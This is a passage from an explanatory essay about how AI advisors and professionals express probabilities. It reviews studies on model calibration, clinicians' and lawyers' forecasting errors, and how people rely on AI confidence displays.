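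Jackson and colleagues then instructed the models to give a single number every time. On average, the models put "common" at 36%, whereas European labels define it as 1% to 10%. The figure was 16.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24.5% for Grok 2.0, 38.5% for ChatGPT-4o and 65.5% for Gemini 2.0. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to lay people than to the official definitions. For "common", this is true of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini, but Claude and Grok were closer, in percentage points, to the official limit of 10%. In 33 of 40 combinations of model and word, the number also changed significantly with the tone of the question or the severity of the condition.

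A side effect that strikes 5% of patients shows how these misreadings could combine.

| Stage | How it describes the side effect | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | "5 in 100 patients" | 5% |
| European drug label | "Common" | 1% to under 10% |
| AI model asked what "common" means | A number, if it gives one | 36% on average |
| Patient interpreting "common" herself | No number | 59% on average |

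If the model repeats the word or gives no definition, the patient will probably keep thinking that the side effect is more likely than not. If the model gives "36%", she is closer to the truth, but the figure is still seven times too high, and she may mistake it for a fact about the drug. It is misleading evidence for her decision, because the model has only translated a word that someone else had chosen to stand for a number.

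The model should instead look up the trial result and tell her "about 5 in 100". If it can't find the trial, it can at least explain that "common" on a European label means between 1 and 10 in 100, which is less exact than "36%" but far more useful.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the four models in that study. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and small models such as GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B. It asked each model ten times to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

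The models' average numbers for the expressions were in the same order as people's and mostly similar to them. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Apart from fixed points such as "certain", the models tended to give higher numbers than people, so users could underestimate the probabilities behind a model's words. If a model describes a 25% chance of a side effect as "unlikely", a patient may take that to be 18% and feel safer than she should. Petridis and colleagues suspected that the gap was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the difference averaged only about two percentage points and the evidence for it was weak.

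The estimates for "possible" also show how much the setting can affect these results. The models Jackson and colleagues tested put it at 30%, below the 43% people gave in health studies, while models in the newer test gave much higher estimates than people did. The medical context may explain some of this difference, and so may the newer test's instructions, which defined 50 as equally likely to happen or not and could have drawn answers toward the middle. Petridis and colleagues didn't test "common" or "rare", so their results don't show whether newer models have learned what European labels mean.

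They also checked whether each model used words consistently by giving it a number, asking for a matching word, and then asking, in a separate query, what number that word stood for. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15, GPT-5.4 nano by 27 and Llama 3 8B by 28. A company that builds a legal or medical assistant on a small, cheap model therefore has more reason to worry about the assistant's words, because when such a model turns an estimate into "likely", the word may convey almost no information about the estimate.

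A model that is consistent in that test may still choose its words poorly in an ordinary answer, where nobody has supplied a number. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and several smaller or older models answer questions and express their uncertainty in words. For each word, they calculated the score that best predicted whether the model's answers were correct, and compared it with the number people attach to the word.

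On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's "almost certain" had a score of 0.68, compared with 0.92 for people. Its "very likely" scored 0.36, compared with 0.85, and its "likely" scored zero. That zero shouldn't be taken literally, because Duan and colleagues acknowledge that scores for rarely used words are unstable, and they fitted the scores to a few hundred questions per subject. On one set of school math problems, translating GPT-4o's words into the numbers people attach to them separated right answers from wrong ones less well than guessing.

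These scores measure confidence in answers, not the probability of outcomes. A model could use "very likely" badly for its answers to science questions and still use it sensibly for the chance that a treatment will work. But nobody should assume that it does, and users can't tell from the word alone. A developer who wants to keep verbal probabilities would have to test what each word means when its model uses it, and repeat the test for the next model. Even if the model used the words consistently, readers would still need the number beside them.

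## Whether AI advisors' numbers are accurate

Adding a numerical probability to a word like "likely" helps a patient or client only if the number is roughly right. It doesn't have to be perfect, because the alternative is usually a doctor's or lawyer's estimate, and researchers have found large errors in those.

### How accurate professionals are

In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors to estimate the survival time of 468 patients they had just referred to Chicago hospices. An estimate counted as accurate if the patient lived for between 67% and 133% of the predicted time. 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too long and 17% were too short.

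On average, the doctors predicted 5.3 times the actual survival time, but extreme cases inflate that figure. A doctor who says "30 days" about a patient who dies after two has overestimated by a factor of 15. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports a median prediction of 77 days and a median survival of 24 days for the same study, a ratio of about three.

Doctors aren't always too optimistic. In most of the 17 studies in that review that asked for a survival time, the typical estimate was too long, but in one it was 86 days too short. Zhong and Lynn also questioned whether doctors make large, systematically optimistic errors, which didn't fit their experience in a study of more than 8,000 seriously ill hospital patients. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a study of 1,833 people with advanced cancer, doctors and nurses jointly predicted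 whether each patient would live for days, weeks or at least months, and were right 62% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that happened within a week.

Part of the difficulty may come from asking for a single survival time. When Stockler and colleagues asked oncologists for a range of survival times and the share of patients for each, the oncologists were well calibrated.

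### What a positive test means

Diagnosis allows a more direct check on probabilities, because published evidence and some arithmetic can supply the right answer. Suppose 2% of people like the patient have a disease, and she tests positive for it. The test has 90% sensitivity, so it detects 90% of people with the disease, and 90% specificity, so it clears 90% of people without it. Of 1,000 people like her, 20 have the disease, and 18 of them test positive. Of the 980 who don't have it, 98 test positive anyway. Her chance of having the disease is therefore

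$$\frac{18}{18 + 98} \approx 0.16$$

or about 16%. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If 10% of people like her had the disease, there would be 90 true positives and 90 false ones, and the same test result would mean a 50% chance.

Clinicians find it hard to work out how likely a disease is from a test result. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care, about half of them doctors still in training. One question gave them all the figures they needed to calculate the chance that someone who tests positive has a disease. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test detects every case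 but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The correct answer is about 2%, but the median response was 95%.

The survey also described four patients, and the clinicians typically overestimated their chance of disease both before and after testing. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and a positive mammogram, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 50%, while the evidence supported 3% to 9%. With urine cultures, the typical clinician adjusted the estimate by about the right amount after the result, but started from a 20% chance of infection when the evidence supported at most 1%.

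*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* offers a more charitable explanation, that clinicians may have raised their numbers because missing a disease is worse than treating a healthy person. This could explain some of the answers about patients, but hardly the 95% for an imaginary disease. If it is right, a patient who hears such a number is getting advice presented as a probability. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 Istanbul doctors, found the same tendency to overestimate as among American clinicians.

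### Lawyers predicting their own cases

In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers with a case heading for trial for the minimum result they would consider a win and the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 cases. The lawyers' average estimate was 64%, and they met their goals in 57% of cases.

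| Whom the lawyer represented | Number of lawyers | Average estimate | Goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50% | 44% |

The overall error was seven points, but civil plaintiffs' lawyers overestimated by 13. An error that large could mislead the client described earlier, who should go to trial only if her chance of winning is above 55%.

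The lawyers' estimates also did little to separate strong cases from weak ones. Lawyers who gave 45% or less estimated 27% on average, but they met their goals 48% of the time. The most confident civil lawyers estimated 81% on average and met their goals 63% of the time. A client who relied on either estimate would have badly misjudged her chances.

Lawyers with more than ten years of experience were no better calibrated than the rest. One reason may be that they don't learn from their mistakes. When the researchers asked afterward, 66% said they had met their goal, more than actually had. Asking some lawyers beforehand why they might fail didn't improve their calibration, and 18 of them wouldn't name any reason.

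The lawyers set their own goals, and a settlement could count as success, so the 57% figure is not a win rate at trial. The results also leave out many of the 859 lawyers who first took part, mostly because their trials were postponed until after the study ended.

*Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports six studies in which lawyers gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail. A lawyer who lists five ways to win could therefore become more confident without learning anything new.

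Results at trial are weaker evidence of overconfidence. Trueman (2025), in *Why lawyers misjudge trial outcomes in mediation*, writes that plaintiffs who could have settled do worse at trial about 60% of the time. But going to trial can still be worth the risk if the possible award is large enough.

### Three ways to get a probability from a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask it to write one, as a patient would in a chat. The other two ways are mainly for developers and researchers.

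A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A developer can ask "Will this patient die in the hospital? A. Yes, B. No" and read the probability of the token "A". Or the developer can ask the same question 30 times and count how often the model answers "yes".

Token probabilities and repeated samples are better suited to measuring a model's confidence in its answer than the probability of an outcome. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of dying and the model estimates this correctly. If it is asked whether she will die and must answer "yes" or "no", it should answer "no" in every sample, because she will probably survive. The share of "yes" answers would then be 0%, even though her risk is 30%.

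In practice, a model's answer often varies when the same question is repeated, so the share of "yes" answers carries some information about risk. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on predicting medical risks, found that averaging repeated answers beat a single written probability only at around 30 samples, which takes proportionally more computation. It also found that a model's written reasoning about a patient usually supports one outcome instead of weighing both. Ten samples can therefore include equally confident arguments that the same patient will die and that she will live.

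*Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) tested written and token probabilities on the records of 660 hospital patients. Two models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, estimated whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. Both kinds of probability had an average AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The token probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, so they barely distinguished one patient from another. Developers have since released far better models, but the result shows that a precise figure from inside a model can be uninformative about the patient.

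### The chance that the answer is right

Token probabilities did much better on exam questions, where the task is to judge whether an answer is correct. In mid-2024, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, 2025). Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

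Almost all the models' confidence ratings were high. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was typically 100%, but it got 60% of the questions right. The best model, GPT-4o, got 89% right. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than its written confidence did (AUROC 0.87 versus 0.70).

GPT-4o's Brier score for written confidence was 0.10, which looks excellent. But a model that is right 89% of the time could get the same score by writing "89%" after every answer, since

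$$0.89 \times 0.11 \approx 0.10$$

Its written confidence therefore added almost nothing, by this measure, to knowing how often the model was right overall.

Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that models write in their answers with token probabilities, using six open large language models and five medical datasets. Token probabilities were almost always better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The written numbers were mostly multiples of ten. Sometimes a model chose one of two answers but gave it a probability below 50%, which implied that the other was more likely. The gap between the methods was generally wider for small models.

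All of these models are old, and newer ones get more questions right. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 answered 84% of 107 questions correctly, while neurology residents averaged 65%. Greater accuracy can improve calibration even if a model still gives its wrong answers probabilities as high as its right ones.

More recent tests suggest that newer models still have this problem. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often grew more certain of a diagnosis as a case went on, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test in psychiatry, the leading models diagnosed most accurately but still often committed to a diagnosis when they should have asked for more information. Prompting them to be careful mostly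 made them hold back too often instead.

### The chance that a patient has a disease

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4 directly with clinicians on this kind of question. They gave GPT-4 the same five cases that Morgan and colleagues had given 553 clinicians, and ran each case 100 times. These are the median estimates after a positive test.

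| Case | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| Imaginary disease, all figures supplied | 2% | 95% | 2% |

GPT-4 was much better than the clinicians on two cases, about the same on two and worse on one. Its average error was smaller than theirs in every case after a negative test and in all four cases that asked for an estimate before testing. Some of this advantage came from consistency, because 100 runs of one model vary less than 553 people do. Consistency also benefits patients, who normally see one doctor and can't average the answers of hundreds.

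The patient in the infection case was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The question called this a possible urinary tract infection, and GPT-4 apparently accepted that description, while some clinicians recognized that bacteria without symptoms are usually not an infection. A patient could mislead an AI in the same way by asking, "How likely is it that my infection is serious?"

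In the heart case, GPT-4 started from a sensible 3% but jumped to 69% after a positive stress test. According to the evidence Morgan and colleagues gathered, a positive result should multiply the odds of disease by at most about 2.7, raising 3% to only about 8%. GPT-4 applied Bayes' theorem to the imaginary disease, where the question supplied the figures, but not to the heart case, where it had to supply the test's accuracy itself. An AI advisor could avoid this mistake by looking up the base rate and the test's accuracy, then showing the calculation so that a doctor can check it.

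Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same five cases to OpenAI's o1-preview. Its estimates were similar to GPT-4's, except on the stress test, where they were closer to the evidence, but it was far better than GPT-4 at choosing how to manage patients. The related o1 model also beat two experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency patients on arrival, naming the right or nearly right condition in 66% of 79 cases, against 54% and 48% for the doctors. So a model can be better than doctors at diagnosis but not much better than an older model at estimating probabilities.

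Five short cases are too few to establish how AI compares with clinicians in general. The reference figures also came from published studies and an expert panel, not from following the patients described. But the clinicians' errors were so large that an AI could improve on them without being very accurate.

### Survival and death in the hospital

Researchers have given newer models harder tests, using records of real patients whose outcomes were known. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Sol to predict survival for patients with five types of cancer. They used one public dataset and one private dataset that the model couldn't have seen in training. For comparison, they trained a separate statistical model for each cancer in each dataset.

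GPT-5.6-Sol came close to these specialized models at estimating how long patients would live. For lung cancer in the public dataset, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the statistical model. For prostate cancer, its error was smaller than the statistical model's, at 5.5 years against 6.6. These errors are large for someone planning the rest of her life. They are also estimates, because many patients were still alive when the records ended.

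It was worse than the statistical model at telling which patients were at higher risk. The statistical model scored higher on a version of the AUROC for survival times, for every cancer in both datasets. For prostate cancer in the public data, the statistical model scored 0.82, compared with 0.75.

GPT-5.6-Sol was also poorly calibrated. According to the paper's results section, it failed a calibration test for every cancer in both datasets, but according to the discussion, it passed for two cancers in the private dataset. Either way, it failed most of the tests. Its predictions were too pessimistic over longer periods, whereas the hospice doctors had been too optimistic. No doctor made predictions for these patients, so the study can't show whether an oncologist would have done better.

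Asking the model again wouldn't have exposed its mistakes. When the researchers ran it on the public dataset three times, its predictions for a typical patient varied by only about three months. A patient could easily take that consistency as a sign of accuracy.

*MedJev* (2026) shows that a model can rank patients well by risk and still give very inaccurate probabilities. MedJev, a medical AI model, gave hospital patients an average 31% chance of dying there, but only 2.6% died. Giving every patient a 3% chance would have been far better calibrated. After the researchers adjusted the model's probabilities using actual outcomes, the average gap between predicted and observed rates fell from 29 percentage points to less than one. But an adjustment fitted to one task didn't reliably work on another, so a developer can't rely on a single adjustment for every medical question.

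Ranking patients by risk may be easier for these models than giving accurate probabilities. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a language model with no special training ranked cancer patients by their risk of dying within 90 days of leaving the hospital. It did about as well as statistical models trained on several hundred to more than a thousand patients for each cancer. Showing it the records and outcomes of similar patients didn't improve the ranking. The paper concludes that a hospital would have to calibrate such scores on its own patients before using them. Someone typing her symptoms into a chat can't do that.

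### Lawsuits and savings

We can't tell from the medical results how well an AI would estimate a client's chance of winning in court. Hospital records describe every patient in much the same terms, but an AI usually hears only one side of a lawsuit, from a client who may not know what documents the other side has. Lawyers have this problem too, but they can question the client and read the file.

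A convincing test would follow the method of Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues. Researchers would give a model the case file before trial, ask for the probability of a defined result, and wait for the outcome. Using old cases would be quicker, but the model might have read the judgments during training. The test would need to report both calibration and discrimination, because a model could often be right by always predicting the usual winner.

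The human standard for accuracy is low. Telling every plaintiff in the 2010 study that her lawyer had a 52% chance of meeting the goal would have been better calibrated than giving her the lawyer's own estimate. An AI could match that calibration by knowing only the 52% base rate. To be more useful than the base rate, its estimates would have to distinguish strong cases from weak ones, which the lawyers did poorly. Success at forecasting elections or interest rates wouldn't prove that an AI could do this, because those forecasts can draw on polls, market prices and public debate, none of which usually exist for a private dispute.

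Nobody will know for decades whether an AI's forecast for the saver was right. Pooling forecasts for many savers wouldn't solve the problem, because they would all live through the same markets. If 10,000 people were told in the same year that their savings had an 80% chance of lasting, and a long slump followed, most of them might run out of money, and the forecast would look terrible even if it had been reasonable.

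### Which numbers match the professionals'

The comparison comes out differently for each kind of question.

| Question | Professionals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What does this test result mean, given the base rate and the test's accuracy? | Usually far too high | Better, and GPT-4 already gave the correct answer in 2023 |
| How likely is this disease, from a description? | Usually too high | Often closer, but sometimes just as wrong after a positive test |
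| How long will a cancer patient live? | Often too optimistic, though good with ranges in one study | Close to specialized models on average, but poorly calibrated and untested against doctors on the same patients |
| Will this patient die in the hospital? | Not compared on the same patients | Can rank patients well, but the percentages may be far too high without local adjustment |
| Will the client win? | Somewhat too high, especially for plaintiffs | Not shown by any of these tests |
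| Will the savings last thirty years? | Depends on assumed returns | Unknown until decades have passed |

A newer model may do better on any of these, but its developer would have to show this separately for each kind of question. O1-preview's skill at diagnosis and MedJev's ability to rank patients didn't guarantee that their probabilities were good.

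## Whether numbers lead people to rely too much on AI

An AI's probability can be close to the truth for one question and far off for another, and a patient who reads "about 30%" can't tell which it is. Critics of numbers worry that she will believe it either way. The number could make her trust the AI more than its accuracy warrants, or it could fail to help her tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

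### Being warier and choosing better

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no medical questions and gets 80 right. Each time, the user either follows its answer or chooses the opposite. The invented figures in the table show how two ways of displaying uncertainty might change her choices.

| What the user does | No display | Display that makes her warier of every answer | Display that helps her spot errors |
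|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 72 | 60 | 76 |
| Rejects right advice (underreliance) | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Follows wrong advice (overreliance) | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| **Correct decisions** | **74** | **65** | **88** |

The warier user follows wrong advice less often, but she makes nine fewer correct decisions because most of the advice she now rejects is right. An experiment that measured only trust would not detect this drop in correct decisions.

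In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured both people's agreement with an AI and their accuracy. They asked 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The hedges used no numbers and expressed uncertainty about the AI's answer, not about an outcome in the world.

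| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy by nine points. The changes from impersonal hedges were smaller and could have been due to chance.

However, the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges could still make people more careful, and participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet 34% of the time when an answer was hedged, against 23% when it wasn't. General wariness worked well because this AI was wrong half the time.

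The same wariness could do harm with a better AI. In the group with impersonal hedges, adding a hedge to a right answer cut participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. Adding one to a wrong answer raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the average effect of a hedge in percentage points would be

$$0.9 \times (-11.7) + 0.1 \times 15.2 \approx -9$$

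First-person hedges would do less damage, about two points. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and people might pay less attention to hedges from an AI they knew to be reliable. But the figures show why "I'm not sure" needs to appear mostly on wrong answers, and the same applies to a low percentage.

### Percentages beside an answer

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested numerical displays with the same kind of medical questions. Their 192 participants had university degrees but no medical jobs, and the AI was again right on four of the eight questions. One group saw only the AI's answers. The other three also saw percentages for the AI's uncertainty about its answer. The second group saw a single percentage for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the AI's reasoning. The fourth saw uncertain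 words shaded red and could hover over any word to see its percentage.

| Display | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One percentage for the answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| A percentage for each step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| A percentage for each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

The single percentage, which is closest to what an assistant would write in a chat, didn't make people agree with the AI more often. It made them less sure of their own answers without making those answers more accurate. It also didn't help them spot errors. Without a display, participants followed 83% of the AI's right answers and 52% of its wrong ones. With the single percentage, they followed fewer right answers (77%) and more wrong ones (55%), though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

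Among the more detailed displays, percentages for individual words increased agreement with the AI but not accuracy. People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps opened links to check answers on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. It may also have made people think somebody had already checked the answer.

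The percentages were probably part of the problem. They came from GPT-4o mini, a small model, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers for which its uncertainty was accurate, because they wanted to reflect how models behave in practice. So the experiment is evidence against showing people inaccurate percentages, and more accurate ones might work better. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which showing a system's numerical confidence helped people judge the sentiment of texts and answer questions better.

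*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of percentages with words. Each of its 5,151 participants, all American AI users, saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer, which was either right or wrong. The question was about houseplant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw one of five additions: a label saying "high" or "low" confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the AI's sources, or those icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". The percentages again described confidence in the answer.

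Participants who saw a percentage trusted the chatbot least. Their trust was slightly lower than that of participants who saw the plain label (by 0.13 standard deviations) or the source icons (by 0.16), and not clearly different from that of participants shown none of these. This is evidence against the idea that percentages inflate trust.

But the confidence displays barely helped people judge the answers. On a five-point accuracy scale, participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62, so a typical reader still thought a low-confidence answer was fairly accurate. Those averages combine percentages with the three worded displays, and the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the format.

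Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Most still preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. An assistant could prevent some of this confusion by writing "there's about an 85% chance that this dose is right" instead of "85% confident".

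In a separate survey of 1,000 American users by the same researchers, 79% said it was important to know when an AI is unsure about medical advice, 77% about legal matters and 72% about financial planning. Yet asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer, so users will rarely learn an assistant's confidence if it gives it only when asked.

The main experiment measured trust rather than reliance, which is an important limitation. Participants rated a screenshot and didn't have to decide anything. Someone who rates their trust in a chatbot at 3 out of 5 might still take the dose it recommends.

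### Precise figures and fluent prose

Research on human advisors gives some support to the claim that a precise figure persuades because it is precise. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, cite experiments in which people preferred advisors who gave precise estimates. They also cite Løhre and Teigen, who found that people trusted precise forecasts more than vaguer ones, although a precise forecast is less likely to include the actual outcome. In another study they describe, more people recommended evacuating before a possible volcanic eruption when they saw a range such as 73–83% than when they saw words. Its researchers thought the numbers had sounded more certain.

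In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, however, participants trusted the chatbot least when it showed a percentage. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark doubtful passages in AI-written biographies and explanations. Very specific details often made them suspicious, but so did vague passages, and the details were facts such as dates, not probabilities.

These findings may be compatible. Jenkins and colleagues draw on earlier research for the principle that people want a statement to be about as precise as its subject allows. If so, a percentage might impress people in fields where they expect calculation and put them off in other fields. The experiments on AI answers and volcanoes also used mostly round percentages, such as 20%, 30% and 85%. An AI that told a client she had a 68.4% chance of winning might seem either more authoritative or slightly ridiculous.

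Defenders of numbers reply that fluent prose makes people rely too much on AI even when it contains no numbers. The evidence for this is stronger. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging or percentages, only 33% of participants' answers were correct, compared with 65% among people who had no AI.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how people judge such prose. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates tended to be too high. The estimates also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' token probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So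 the token probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

Participants were more confident in an answer with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, than in a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer worried about overreliance might therefore reduce it more by shortening explanations than by banning percentages.

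Steyvers and colleagues then looked at cases in which the wording matched the model's token probabilities, with "I am not sure" used for a low probability and "I am sure" for a high one. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Words can therefore convey confidence in an answer if the developer bases them on a good underlying number. This result came from sorting responses the researchers had already collected, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

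Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across those experiments, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. A low number is most useful to someone who can consult another source, such as a patient who can respond to "I'm only about 60% sure" by asking her doctor.

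The reply about fluent prose means that an AI without numbers isn't a safe alternative. But numbers may still be harmful, since an assistant could add an unjustified "90%" to a long, confident explanation.

### When the unlikely event happens

If a well-calibrated AI tells many patients that they each have a 20% chance of a side effect, about one in five will get it, and some of those who do may conclude that the AI misled them.

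Jenkins and colleagues tested how people react to a human expert when an event the expert had judged unlikely happens. In their first experiment, 291 participants read a volcanologist's forecast about whether lava would travel 3.5 kilometers from an erupting volcano. The forecast was "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed, then rated the expert again after learning that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 kilometers.

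The expert lost credibility with every version, least with the number alone and most with "unlikely" alone. Putting "unlikely" before the number also led to a significantly greater loss than giving the number alone. Participants rated the number alone the least incorrect forecast, though all four versions were supposed to mean the same thing. Format explained only about 8% of the variation in how much credibility the expert lost.

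Protecting its reputation is a poor reason for an AI to give numbers. Collins and Mandel found that an advisor who gave a number was judged more credible than one who said "unlikely" if the event happened, but less credible if it did not. The two effects were of similar size in their first experiment, at 0.96 and 0.80 standard deviations. An event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five, so over many forecasts an advisor who said "unlikely" might gain more credibility than she lost.

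It isn't always good for an advisor to keep her credibility, either. If an AI gives a 20% chance to events that happen half the time, each user who is surprised by one may reasonably think that 20% events do sometimes happen. The AI can then keep its credibility despite forecasting badly, until somebody compares many of its forecasts with their outcomes.

People also react strongly when they learn whether an AI's answer was right. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who had seen a confidence display lost an average of 1.4 points of trust on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong and gained half a point if it was right. The loss was larger when the stated confidence was high. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the format of the confidence display no longer made a clear difference. Ulmer and colleagues describe similar findings about human speakers,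 who are persuasive when they sound confident but lose credibility if listeners find out they were wrong, whereas trust in speakers who hedge lasts better.

Warren and colleagues suggest that AI developers may do better with cautious confidence displays. That makes sense for a model that overstates its confidence. But an AI that said "60%" about answers that were right 85% of the time would make users more likely to reject good advice, as the warier user in the first table does.

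### Relying on a forecast

All four experiments on AI answers concerned the chance that the answer was right. The volcano and stock market experiments concerned the chance of an outcome, but their forecasters were human. Neither kind of experiment directly shows how a patient would react if an AI told her that a treatment had a 30% chance of working.

The reactions could differ, because a patient can check whether the AI has named the right drug but may have no way to check a 30% chance that the drug will help her. She still has to weigh that chance against the side effects. Researchers also can't sort forecasts into the four rows of the first table by each patient's outcome, since a treatment with a 70% chance of working will sometimes fail.

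A better measure for forecasts is the weight of advice, which Kim and colleagues mention as a more direct test of reliance when people state their own view first. Suppose a client thinks she has a 40% chance of winning her lawsuit. The AI says 70%, and she changes her estimate to 60%. She has moved 20 of the 30 points toward the AI, so the weight she gave its advice is

$$\frac{60 - 40}{70 - 40} \approx 0.67$$

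Whether two thirds is too much depends on how accurate the AI has been in similar cases and how much she knows without it. If its estimates don't separate strong cases from weak ones, she should move only as far as the base rate justifies. She may be relying on the AI too little if its estimates separate them much better than she can.

Researchers could use this measure to compare the effects of words and numbers. For past lawsuits with known results, they would have an AI of known accuracy tell some people "good prospects" and others "about 70%", and record each person's estimate before and after. If the people who saw numbers moved their estimates further toward the AI's than those who saw words, even when the AI was inaccurate, the critics would be right about overreliance. If they moved further mainly when the AI was accurate, the numbers would be helping.

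## What the law does with a stated number

Vague wording protects an advisor from lawsuits less than they might expect. A client who turns down a settlement because her advisor gave her a 70% chance of winning, and then loses, may want to sue. Fear of this gives professionals a reason to say "good prospects" instead, and AI developers could train their models to do the same. But courts have found lawyers negligent for confident words and have excused others whose predictions were wrong, and a Scottish health board lost a case because a doctor didn't mention a risk. Courts developed these rules for human professionals, and how far they apply to AI is largely unsettled.

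### What doctors have to tell patients

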